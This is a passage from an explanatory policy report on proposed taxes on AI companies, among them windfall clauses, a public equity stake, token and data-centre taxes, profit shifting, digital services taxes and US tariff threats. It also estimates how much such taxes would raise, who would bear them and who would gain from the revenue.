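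Companies could also promise to share extreme profits long before they earn them. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues propose that a company sign a binding contract to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold, set as a share of world output. In their illustration, the company would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%. They argue that directors could justify signing because the promise earns goodwill and, since such profits are unlikely, has a low expected cost.

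The table compares yearly claims on two imaginary companies, assuming world output of $120 trillion.

| | Profit of $20 billion | Profit of $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax at 21% | $4.2 billion | $420 billion |
| Sanders's 50% stake, after corporate tax | $7.9 billion | $790 billion |
| A 5% stake, after corporate tax | $0.79 billion | $79 billion |
| Windfall clause, on profit before tax | nothing | $170.8 billion |

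The windfall clause would not interfere with ordinary companies, but it would protect the public only against an extreme concentration of profit in a company that had signed it. It also depends on reported profit, and companies generally deduct research spending from that profit at once, so a company that spent everything it earned on research would owe nothing. A public shareholder would still benefit if the research raised the share price.

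### Would the courts allow it?

The US Constitution gives Congress broad power to levy excise taxes, but requires it to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population. A state with 1% of the population would have to supply 1% of the revenue, even if almost nobody there owned AI shares. That would be unworkable for a tax on shares. The 16th Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule.

Bearer-Friend calls the proposal an excise tax on the business of generative AI, and the Sanders bill uses the same label. But *Sharing the Algorithm* concedes in a footnote that courts are likely to see it as a property tax in economic effect, and a tax on owning property is the classic direct tax. Opponents would therefore make the label one of their first targets.

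They could also argue that the tax takes private property without compensation. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court let Maryland require oyster businesses to pay a tax in shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on the case to show that a tax need not be payable in cash. The case supports that point, but it involved a state tax, and the rule on direct taxes binds only the federal government. The Court also treated shells as ordinary goods of trade. Publicly traded shares are nearly as interchangeable as cash, but shares in a private company may have no ready buyer.

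Courts are more likely to find a taking when the government singles out a few owners, demands a particular piece of property and earmarks it for a particular use. The Sanders bill demands particular property and arguably singles out a few owners, but its spending goals are broad. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that issuing new shares confiscates nothing, since existing owners keep all their shares and only the value of those shares falls. That argument is easier to accept for a 10% stake than for a 50% stake with board seats. If the government lost, it would owe the owners fair market value, which Sanders estimates at $7 trillion.

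### What happens to investment

Officials must value a company to collect a wealth tax, but they can collect half of its shares without knowing what the shares are worth. The Sanders bill would still require some valuation, because the commission needs yearly values for private companies to calculate the 5% payout, and companies would have to divide assets and debts between their AI and other businesses.

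If investors believed that the tax would never be repeated, taking half of the existing shares would not discourage new projects, because no decision made today could change the amount already due. The bill's tax on later share issues, however, would discourage new projects. Suppose a company worth $100 billion after the tax, half of it privately owned, wants to raise $10 billion for a data centre by selling shares. It must give the Treasury as many new shares as it sells. If the data centre is worth exactly what it costs, the company is then worth $110 billion, and private owners hold half, or $55 billion. The new investors' shares are worth the $10 billion they paid, which leaves the original private owners with $45 billion, a loss of $5 billion. They would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

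The company could avoid this by paying for the data centre out of profits or by borrowing, because the Treasury would then bear half of the cost and receive half of the return. This would favour established companies with large profits over young ones that depend on selling shares. Paying employees in shares would also become expensive, since the company would have to give the Treasury a share for each one it gave an employee. Congress could fix much of this by letting the fund buy its half of each new issue at the market price, although the fund would then need cash.

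The $200 million threshold also creates a sudden jump in tax. The owners of a start-up worth $5 billion would lose about $2.5 billion if its sales grew from $199 million to $201 million. Some owners would keep sales below the threshold, and others might sell the business to a company that already paid the tax. A rate that rose gradually with sales would remove the jump.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that a tax paid in shares would reduce investment in AI, but they think the industry's lucrative prospects would outweigh most of the effect. Their argument is about a minority stake. Harpaz (2025), reviewing their article in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, asks whether the United States would fall behind if it adopted the tax alone. Axios raises the separate objection that public pension funds and retirement accounts hold many of the shares that would lose value. Households without shares would still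 gain substantially, because half of all Americans own very little stock and everyone would receive the same payment.

### One owner for every rival

Under the Sanders bill, the federal government would hold half of OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors. American Action Forum warns that directors with the same instructions would tend to vote the same way at each company, so rivals would compete less. For this reason, US antitrust law already prohibits one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the directors have the same goals.

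Bearer-Friend and Polcz point to public pension funds, which hold $5.3 trillion and own shares in many competing companies without running them. The comparison supports their own proposal better than it supports the bill, because a pension fund rarely owns more than a few per cent of a company.

The government would also regulate the companies it held shares in. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out that the government also buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them. He adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil revenue that already belonged to the state. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from the knowledge and creative work of millions of people.

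Even a small stake could affect regulation. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which gives the government a financial reason to help it grow. The fund's aims would also conflict. If an AI company planned a product that would replace 100,000 workers and add $40 billion to its value, the fund would gain $20 billion and payments to every household would rise, but the fund's directors are supposed to protect workers. Peter Coy of the New York Times, in a column excerpted by TaxProf Blog, asks how the managers should vote when the interests of investors and the public diverge. The bill requires directors to put the public goals first, but offers no way to rank jobs against payments to households.

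Non-voting shares would avoid most of these conflicts over control. Bearer-Friend acknowledges that earlier proposals to replace the corporate income tax with a tax in shares generally used non-voting shares. The public would keep the same claim on profits but give up its say in how companies develop AI. It would have to rely on the other shareholders to insist on dividends and on regulators to prevent harm. The government would still profit when AI companies grew.

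## Avoidance, relocation and the limits of national taxes

A company that faces a new tax on AI can pay it, or it can change where it buys AI, runs it or reports its profit. Doing so within the law is avoidance, while hiding facts from the tax authority is evasion, which is illegal. The difference depends on how the law is worded. If a token tax covers only sales, the example firm avoids it lawfully by running an open-weight model on its own computers. If the tax also covers a firm's own use, doing the same thing without reporting it is evasion. Lawmakers can reduce avoidance by choosing a different tax base, but they need audits to catch evasion.

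| Lawful route | Taxes it can defeat | Taxes it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI from a foreign provider | Token or revenue tax on domestic sellers | Tax on the customer's purchase |
| Running an open-weight model in-house | Any tax on AI sales | Layoff tax; tax on the firm's profit |
| Moving data centres abroad | Taxes on electricity, equipment or data centre receipts | Tax on AI sales to domestic customers |
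| Licensing a model from a low-tax subsidiary | Corporate income tax; windfall profits tax | Tax on sales; public stake in the parent company |
| Bundling AI into other products | Taxes on AI sales or AI profits | Value-added tax; ordinary corporate tax |
| Repricing sales between related companies | Taxes on sales or profits | Tax on what the final customer pays |

### Buying AI abroad and taxing the customer

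Suppose a 3% tax applies only to AI companies in the United States, and the example firm's supplier adds it to the $200,000 bill. The firm can save $6,000 a year by switching to a foreign supplier. To switch, it has to change some code, test the new model on its own work and check that its contracts allow it to send customers' data abroad. That may cost more than $6,000, but a bank that spends $100 million a year on AI would save $3 million. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) summarises token-tax critic David Friedman's argument that a tax on providers amounts to a subsidy for foreign AI.

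A destination-based tax removes this advantage, because the tax owed depends on where the customer is. The example firm would owe the 3% whether it bought from California or Shanghai. Value-added taxes already work this way, and about 170 countries have one, according to Bloomberg Government.

With a 20% value-added tax, a household that subscribes to a foreign chatbot for $20 a month pays $24, and the AI company sends the extra $4 to the household's government. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already collect tax on digital and cloud services from the seller at checkout. The seller identifies the customer's country from evidence such as the billing address and payment card, and in the European Union it can register once for all member states. A household would need a false address and a foreign card to save $4 a month. Small foreign sellers that never register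 are harder to reach, since a tax authority has little power over a company with no staff or property in the country. But a few large companies sell most consumer AI, so the losses are probably small.

Businesses report the tax on imported services themselves. The example firm would record $40,000 of value-added tax on its $200,000 foreign bill and deduct that amount on the same return. It would have no reason to cheat, but the government would collect no revenue on the bill, even though the firm has just replaced ten workers. Banks and hospitals often can't deduct the tax because their own sales are exempt, so with the same bill they would pay most or all of the $40,000.

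To tax business use, a government would have to charge importing firms without letting them deduct the tax, which would give them a reason to hide the purchase. The corporate income tax would discourage this, because a US firm that concealed a $200,000 invoice to save $6,000 would lose a deduction worth $42,000. Firms with no taxable profit would not face this deterrent. A multinational could also avoid the tax by having a foreign subsidiary buy the AI and send only the finished work to the United States.

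*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax that would follow the consumer half of this system. Large AI companies would pay a percentage of what they bill to final users in each country, and sales to businesses would be exempt. Running the model in a low-tax country would not reduce the tax, because the tax would depend on where the customer is.

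### Running models in-house, and hiding the count

A firm that runs its own open-weight model no longer makes the taxed purchase. It has to buy or rent servers and pay someone to maintain them. If that costs the example firm $150,000 a year and the model is good enough, the firm saves money with or without a tax. A 3% tax changes the decision only if running the model in-house would cost between $200,000 and $206,000. Large firms have more to gain because they can spread the cost of engineers over more AI use. The AI Daily Brief predicts that large firms will host their own models and negotiate discounts, leaving small firms to pay the tax.

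Faivre and Cen think that, if the rate were low, few companies that only use AI would start building their own to avoid the tax. They suggest adding a tax on data centres to cover in-house use. If that tax applied only to rented computing, large firms could avoid it by building their own data centres. Taxing the usage of every data centre would prevent this, but the tax would have to be a fixed amount per unit of computing, because a company doesn't bill itself for its own computing.

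H.R. 10044 would tax firms that use open-weight models to cut workforce costs, but enforcing the tax would require finding those firms. Irwin and colleagues consider self-hosted models a core gap in enforcement and suggest an international registry of advanced chips. Like other chip-based checks, a registry would miss small models that run on ordinary computers.

Commercial suppliers can evade a token tax by charging customers for every token and reporting fewer to the government. One proposal, from Irwin and colleagues, would require cloud companies to keep independent records of usage. Where officials could not verify a count, they would charge a standard amount for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is ready, so for now auditors would need access to the models themselves. Cloud records are also less independent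 when one company owns both the cloud and the model, as Google does. A tax on the price is easier to check, since customers keep their invoices.

### Moving the data centres

Representative Salinas's electricity tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would cost a 100-megawatt data centre $8.76 million a year. If the data centre held $3 billion of servers, losing the right to deduct their full cost immediately would cost it another $77 million, in today's money, each time it replaced them. An operator can't move an existing data centre, but it can build its next one abroad. Its customers would barely notice, since an answer takes about a quarter of a second to cross the world.

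Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation's analysts fear investment will go abroad because neither the Warner plan nor the Wyden plan covers data centres outside the United States. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, predicts the same for a tax on computing power. How many operators would leave depends on where else they could go. Industrial electricity in Germany or Britain costs more than twice as much as in the United States, so a 1-cent tax would not send operators there. India is a more attractive alternative because it has given companies that use Indian data centres a 21-year tax holiday, according to Sangeetha G (2026), in *Taxing AI Necessary To Compensate Displaced Workers*.

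A tax based on the customer's location would remove the tax advantage of moving to another country. Several countries could also adopt the same data centre tax, but any country that stayed out would attract more investment.

### Bundling and relabelling

A company that folds AI into ordinary software, as in the office suite example, spends little but gives up the chance to charge separately for AI. Faivre and Cen also expect companies to relabel internal work as non-AI, or to split into specialised firms if the tax covers everything an AI company does. They suggest that a company that markets an AI product should owe the tax on all its data centre activity, so it would have to give up either the AI label or the tax saving. This is a clever rule for now, because investors pay a great deal for the label. It would stop working once customers expected AI in everything and companies no longer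 needed to mention it.

### Shifting profits through licences

Suppose an AI company sells $1 billion of services in a country with a 25% corporate tax. Its local costs are $300 million, so it makes a profit of $700 million and owes $175 million in tax. If a subsidiary in Bermuda owns the model and charges the local company a $650 million licence fee, the local profit falls to $50 million and the tax to $12.5 million.

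Tax law requires related companies to charge each other what strangers would pay, but nobody sells a leading AI model outright to strangers. Kasy (2025), in *Taxation and AI*, points out that companies can use fictitious prices for data and algorithms to move profits to countries with low taxes. Latif (2024), in *Why the U.N. Must Put AI and Data on the Tax Agenda*, adds that AI supply chains that span several countries make it hard to tell where value arises. A company usually has to pay tax when it transfers a valuable asset abroad, so moving a model is cheapest while it is new and hard to value. The move is avoidance if the price is defensible, but evasion if the company invents documents to support it.

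Related companies can also underprice sales to each other to reduce a tax on sales, so H.R. 10044 has a special rule for them. Taxing the price the final customer pays makes the internal price irrelevant.

Economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they earned outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. The FACT Coalition's *New Disclosures Reveal Continued Use of Tax Havens by Major American Corporations* (2026) finds that the practice continues and that major American companies often pay more tax abroad than at home.

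Tax havens only partly explain low US tax bills. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, against an official rate of 21%. Together with Nvidia, these companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Congress could collect much of the lost revenue by changing the deductions in US tax law.

### The global minimum tax after the US exemption

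The global minimum tax is meant to make profit shifting less attractive. It covers groups with annual revenue above €750 million and sets a minimum tax rate of 15% on their profits in each country, according to Thomson Reuters. A country where a group pays less can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

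In the example above, Bermuda now charges 15% on the $650 million licence fee, or $97.5 million. The AI company's saving falls from $162.5 million to $65 million, but the country with the customers still collects only $12.5 million. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, notes that Bermuda, Guernsey and Jersey expect large windfalls from the tax, despite earlier fears that companies would leave.

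The United States obtained an exemption from part of the system after threatening a "revenge tax" on foreign countries whose taxes it considered unfair, Accounting Times reports. Under the agreement of 5 January 2026, US groups remain subject to domestic top-up taxes but are exempt from the parent-country tax and the backstop for fiscal years starting in 2026 or later, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). The European Union has confirmed that it will apply the exemption. Other countries may need up to a year to change their laws, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Says ‘Side-by-Side’ Deal Will be Applied Jan. 1 by Nations* (2026). Only the United States qualifies so far, though FACT Coalition notes that others can apply in 2027 and 2028.

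The exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes, which dozens of countries have. Amgen, GE Aerospace and Mastercard all paid extra tax for 2025 to reach 15% in certain countries, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Firms Likely to See Relief From Global Minimum Tax Dilemma* (2026). In August, RSM's *After the Side-by-Side Package* (2026) described the domestic taxes and filing duties as still in force, and the coordination between US and foreign rules as unsettled. A US AI company can still reduce its tax bill by booking profits in a country without a domestic top-up tax, but it then owes US tax on those foreign profits at roughly 13% to 14%. Countries that collect the 15% may return some of it through new incentives.

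### What happened to digital services taxes

Digital services taxes are the closest existing test of a tax on AI sales. They apply to the revenue that large technology companies earn from users in a country, so shifting profits or moving servers does not reduce the tax. Britain charges 2%, France, Italy and Spain charge 3%, and Austria charges 5% on online advertising only. Colombia, Kenya, Nigeria and Malaysia have also adopted them in recent years, according to Global Trade Alert.

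Britain's digital services tax raised £358 million in its first year, 2020–21, about 30% more than the government had forecast, and roughly £800 million in 2024–25. The companies it taxed did not leave, but they passed on much of the cost. Google added a 2% fee to advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%. An AI company with few competitors could probably pass on a tax in the same way.

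US opposition has been a much bigger obstacle to digital services taxes than avoidance. After investigating foreign digital services taxes in 2020, the United States proposed tariffs of up to 25% on $880 million of goods from six countries, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It dropped the tariffs after countries agreed to replace their taxes with a global system, which never took effect. Canada repealed its 3% tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, to restart trade talks. France scaled a planned increase back to 6% after strong objections from US officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*.

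On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax, even if it had a trade deal. Britain sells the United States about £60 billion of goods a year, about 75 times what its tax raises. Brussels did not back down, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026). In early November, the law firm Reed Smith's tracker still listed the tariff as threatened, not imposed.

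The threat is still credible. In July the United States put a 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing Brazil's rules on digital trade and electronic payments, as well as deforestation and ethanol (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

### Countries that use AI but host no AI company

Suppose the example firm is in a country that imports all its AI and has the same tax rates as the United States. If the fee is $200,000, the firm keeps its saving, and the corporate tax on that saving more than replaces the lost payroll tax, as in the United States. The country can collect this corporate tax without taxing any foreign company.

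If the AI supplier has no competitors and charges $850,000, the firm saves only $11,200 and owes $2,352 in tax on that saving, while most of the gain goes abroad. A 3% tax on the supplier's sales would raise $25,500, and replacing the payroll tax would take a rate of about 14%. The supplier could pass on very little of such a tax, because a fee above $861,200 would make the workers cheaper again. A tax on AI sales is therefore most useful to an importing country when suppliers have market power, which is also when trade threats from the supplier's government matter most.

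Most income tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there. An AI company can serve millions of people without one, so governments turned to taxes on revenue. But Irwin and colleagues would exempt companies below a revenue threshold to protect small domestic firms, and a high threshold leaves mainly American and Chinese companies paying. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) notes that existing digital services taxes typically apply to giants such as Meta, Alphabet and Amazon. The US complains that this is discriminatory. A value-added tax on every seller is easier to defend, though it raises nothing from most business use.

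A fixed charge per token would be especially bad for these countries. According to Friedman's figures in The AI Daily Brief, the same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some languages with little training data. Users of these languages would pay proportionally more tax for the same work.

Governments outside the United States have so far been cautious. In September 2026, the chief economist's division at Israel's finance ministry advised against special taxes on AI agents, robots or computing because it feared they would harm growth and Israeli technology companies (Lior, *The Treasury Against a Tax on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A week later, NEWSru.co.il reported that the ministry expected AI to reduce tax receipts and planned to raise taxes on capital (*Israel's Finance Ministry Prepares a Tax Plan for the AI Revolution*,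 2026). Israel can raise those taxes without a treaty or a dispute with Washington, but they will bring in less if capital moves abroad.

Participants at the International Monetary Fund's October meetings debated taxes on chips, computing power and AI services, according to bangkokbiznews' *IMF Debates an AI Tax* (2026). Such taxes could soften AI's effect on employment but would delay gains in productivity and wages.

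Countries would be less exposed to threats if they acted together. Irwin and colleagues suggest regional coalitions and point out that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite US opposition. Those laws are an imperfect precedent because they didn't take revenue from American companies as directly as a tax would. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that in late October countries asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development to plan further work on taxing the digital economy. United Nations members are negotiating a tax convention that would also cover cross-border services. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* goes further, but a global corporate tax would need the agreement of the United States, which has just won an exemption from the existing one.

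### Would a US tax favour Chinese models?

Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, says a token tax would fall on American companies and make foreign models more attractive. That would be true of a tax charged only on US providers. A destination-based tax would apply equally to a Chinese company's sales to US customers and to US cloud companies that host Chinese open-weight models. It could also exempt exports, as value-added taxes do, so that American companies would not have to charge more than Chinese rivals abroad.

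Even a neutral tax widens the dollar gap between expensive and cheap models. If the example firm could replace its $200,000 American service with a hosted Chinese model for $50,000, it would save $150,000 without a tax and $154,500 with a 3% tax on both. A firm that stayed with the American model when it could have saved $150,000 is unlikely to leave for another $4,500. At 30.6%, the rate needed to replace the firm's lost payroll tax, the saving would reach $195,900, and more firms might switch.

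Past price gaps also suggest that customers don't always move to a cheaper provider. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for its R1 model, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which had similar test scores. OpenAI's annualized revenue still nearly doubled between December 2024 and June 2025. Customers were also paying for things like convenience, reliability and trust.

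Developers who can switch easily do respond to price. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many models through one connection, Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1% of usage in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. No AI tax caused that shift, and OpenRouter's users are not typical of large companies. A tax of a few per cent would only slightly widen the existing price gap between these models and their competitors, but a much higher tax could lead more developers to switch.

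Reason Foundation objects more broadly that taxing computing power would make all American innovation more expensive. This is the production efficiency argument again, and it applies to taxes on business inputs wherever the seller is. It is weaker against taxes on profit. *Why Doesn’t the US Tax Its Big Corporations More?* (Milin, 2026) argues that the United States taxes corporations less than similar countries do and that higher rates would not undermine its competitiveness. *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (Clausing, 2026) proposes strengthening the US corporate tax and aligning it with international collective action, which would also reduce the gain from moving profits abroad.

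### The taxes that are hardest to escape

Taxes are hardest to avoid when they apply to something that can't easily move, such as household spending, land or a data centre that is already built. These taxes don't fall mainly on the owners of AI. A windfall tax on AI profits is meant to, but a company can reduce it by licensing its model from abroad or by reporting AI profits as something else. Buyers can also easily avoid a fixed token charge on domestic sellers by using foreign suppliers or in-house models.

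A public stake in the parent company is a partial exception, since shifting profits does not shrink it. An established US company could not escape just by moving its headquarters, because US tax law still treats it as American if its former shareholders own at least 80% of the new parent. But a start-up could incorporate abroad from the beginning.

Ordinary corporate tax also works better on employers than on AI companies. The example firm has no foreign subsidiary to license software from, so it can't move its $661,200 saving abroad, although a multinational competitor that automated the same jobs could.

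## How much such taxes would raise, who would pay and who would gain

Even a tax that no company could avoid would raise little per person, because AI companies' sales are still small for a country of about 340 million people. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. A 3% tax would take about $2 billion of that, or $6 per US resident. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), and by the end of November its sales were running at about $50 billion a year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Together the two companies sell about $118 billion a year, and a 3% tax on that would raise $3.5 billion, or about $10 per resident.

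This figure is rough. The two companies have calculated revenue differently, and some of their customers are abroad, so a tax on US sales alone would raise less. But other companies sell AI too. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, notes that much of Google's business AI comes bundled with its office software and cloud services. If including other sellers doubled the tax base, the tax would raise about $7 billion, or $21 per resident.

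### What a $1,000 payment would take

Paying every resident $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion. The table shows how large AI sales would have to become for a tax on them to cover that.

| Taxed AI sales a year | Raised at 3% | Per resident | Raised at 10% | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $118 billion (Anthropic and OpenAI now) | $3.5 billion | $10 | $11.8 billion | $35 |
| $1.4 trillion (one forecast of AI spending in 2027) | $42 billion | $124 | $140 billion | $412 |
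| $11.3 trillion | $340 billion | $1,000 | $1.13 trillion | $3,300 |

Sales of $11.3 trillion would be more than a third of what the US economy now produces in a year. On today's sales of $118 billion, the tax rate would have to be 288%. Michel, who quotes the $1.4 trillion forecast, adds that even a 100% tax on that amount would not cover the federal deficit. The forecast probably overstates the base for a tax on AI sales. If it includes chips and data centres as well as AI services, it counts some money twice, because customers' fees for the services help pay for the chips.

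A public fund that owns shares could pay out much more, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect for decades ahead. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, it would need $6.8 trillion to give everyone $1,000 a year. If it owned half of each company, the companies would have to be worth $13.6 trillion in total. Senator Sanders estimates a fund of $7 trillion, slightly more than the $6.8 trillion needed, and Columbia Gorge News calculates that the payment would be about $1,045 a person.

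Only about a fifth of that value would come from the specialist AI developers. Anthropic went public in November at $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Half of each company would together be worth about $1.4 trillion and pay about $200 per resident. The rest of the estimate would have to come from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The estimate is too high if it counts the whole of those companies, because the bill would leave their non-AI businesses out of the fund.

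Share prices this high relative to earnings also make the income unreliable. The 5% payout on half of Anthropic would be $37.5 billion a year, more than half of the company's revenue. Pejic notes that Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to over $110 in the week to December 1, partly because a major share index had added the company.

### Estimates for the proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Revenue | Per resident, per year |
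|---|---|---|
| Salinas: tax on data centre electricity | $1.76 billion a year (sponsor's estimate) | $5 |
| Warner: no expensing for AI data centres | $29.9 billion over ten years (Tax Foundation) | $9 |
| Casar: tax on tokens or AI sales, at 3% | $3.5 billion a year on Anthropic's and OpenAI's current sales | $10 |
| Sanders: half the shares of AI companies | $350 billion a year (sponsor's estimate) | Over $1,000 |

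Representative Casar and his co-sponsors gave no revenue figure when they announced their bill, so the third row is based only on the arithmetic above. Senator Wyden's plan does not set a rate for his excise tax. The Cato Institute (2026) uses 3% as an example. At that rate, a $1 billion data centre with $220 million of revenue and a 15% profit margin would owe $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit.

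Taxes already in force may well collect more from AI than any proposal except the Sanders fund. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, or 3.3% (about $635 per resident), according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). They warn that the gain would be smaller if growth favoured owners over workers. In their slow-growth scenario revenue hardly changes, and even $216 billion is a tenth of the deficit forecast for that year, as Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) notes.

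The AI boom is already raising some states' tax revenue. *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026) reports that California's revenue projections for a three-year period have risen by $53 billion, largely because of AI-driven capital gains. That is about $450 a year for each Californian, without any tax on AI. Minnesota expects a $5.7 billion surplus and credits AI investment for much of the improvement. Neither state regards the money as secure. California still projects deficits, and Minnesota expects spending to exceed revenue by $1.8 billion in 2030–31.

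### Who bears a tax on AI use

A usage tax could end up costing an AI company's owners, its business customers, consumers or workers. When many suppliers compete, economists estimate the customers' share of a small tax as:

customers' share = S/(S + D)

Here S is the percentage by which suppliers increase sales when the price rises by 1%, and D is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases. If S is 4 and D is 1, customers bear four-fifths of the tax, so the example firm pays $4,800 of the $6,000 due on its AI services and the supplier's owners pay $1,200. If an untaxed substitute raises D to 4, each side pays half. Closing off untaxed substitutes, for example by taxing foreign and open-weight models too, lowers D again, which protects revenue but moves more of the cost from AI companies to their customers.

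A supplier with market power behaves differently. Suppose a company spends $4 a month to run a chatbot for each of its 9 million subscribers, charges them $22, and loses half a million of them for every $1 it adds to the price. $22 is its most profitable price. A 3% tax on revenue raises that to $22.06. The tax is 66 cents per subscriber, of which subscribers pay 6 cents and the owners 60. If the government instead charged a fixed 66 cents per subscriber, the most profitable price would be $22.33, and subscribers would pay half. A percentage tax therefore falls more on the owners of a dominant AI company than a fixed charge does, especially when the company's running costs are low.

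Owners can absorb the tax only while they have profit above the normal return. If a developer barely recovers its research costs, the tax would lead investors to put less money into its next model, and customers would eventually pay through higher prices or worse products.

If the example firm and its rivals all pass the tax on to their customers, the firm's $6,000 tax bill adds 60 cents to the price of each of the 10,000 units it sells. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes* describes excise taxes as either evenly spread across income groups or regressive, taking a larger share of income from poorer households. It finds that income and corporate taxes are concentrated among the highest-income households.

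Workers can bear part of the tax when AI helps them do their jobs. If an architecture practice spends $5,000 a year on AI tools for each architect, a 3% tax adds $150 to the cost of employing one, and the practice may recover some of that through smaller pay rises. At 30.6%, the rate that would replace the example firm's lost payroll tax, the extra cost is $1,530. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who co-wrote the study that found a tax bias towards automation, makes a similar objection to taxing computing power. He says the tax would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS.

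### Evidence from other taxes

Excise taxes tend to raise prices quickly. In 2017, Philadelphia began taxing sweetened drinks at 1.5 cents an ounce. Stephan Seiler, Anna Tuchman and Song Yao found that shops passed on 97% of the tax to customers. Sales in the city fell by 46%, but more than half of the lost sales moved to shops outside the city. Google and Amazon also passed on a tax in Britain, through 2% fees. The soft drink market is more competitive than the market for advanced AI, so 97% is probably too high an estimate for a tax on AI sales today. It may be a better guide if many companies end up selling equivalent models.

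The burden of the corporate tax is harder to trace, because the tax might lower workers' wages years later by reducing investment. German towns set their own business tax rates, so Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch could compare wages in towns that raised the rate with wages elsewhere. They concluded that workers bore about half of the tax, with young, female and low-skilled workers bearing more than others. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that workers bear a quarter of the US corporate tax. The difference is partly because a German firm can move to the next town more easily than an American firm can leave the country. Michel expects AI to increase the burden on workers, because capital that can easily move and easily replace labour will move to avoid a tax.

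Patrick Kennedy and colleagues found that after the 2017 US corporate tax cut, earnings rose for the best-paid tenth of each firm's staff, especially executives, but did not change for the other 90%. If a tax increase works the same way in reverse, the workers who bear it would mostly be well paid.

### Who gains from the money

The same $3.5 billion would help very different people depending on how Congress spent it. The job programme row uses an assumed cost of $70,000 a year per job.

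| Use | Who gains | What $3.5 billion would buy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Public jobs | People hired and users of the services | 50,000 jobs |
| Equal cash payments | Everyone | $10 each |
| Lower payroll tax | People in work | $24 for a worker on $80,000 |
| Retraining credits at $2,500 | Employers and staff they keep | 1.4 million credits |
| Payments to workers whose employers blamed AI for layoffs this year | Displaced workers | About $25,000 each |

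H.R. 10044 would spend the money on jobs. According to Rep. Greg Casar, its Work Protection Administration would give grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions to build housing, modernise infrastructure and expand child care and elder care. Ramzanali, who supports the bill, compares it to the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s, which employed more than 3 million people at its peak. At $70,000 each, 3 million jobs would cost $210 billion a year, nearly twice the combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI. The tax could pay for them if AI sales reached $1.4 trillion and rising unemployment had pushed the tax rate to 15%.

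Casar told the New York Times that he found a small universal basic income "dystopic", because Americans want to contribute. He compared relying on retraining alone to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic", according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. A jobs programme concentrates the money on people who need work, and families would also gain child care. But a laid-off accountant may be unable or unwilling to build houses, and people who cannot work would get none of the wages.

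Paying out the revenue in cash would reach everybody. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate and longtime supporter of basic income, wants AI tax revenue to go directly to people. Alaska already pays its residents a dividend funded by oil, which was $1,702 a person in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the Sanders bill. Economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that people spent the money locally, which created jobs and offset any reduction in work. The dividend is too small to show how people would respond to payments they could live on.

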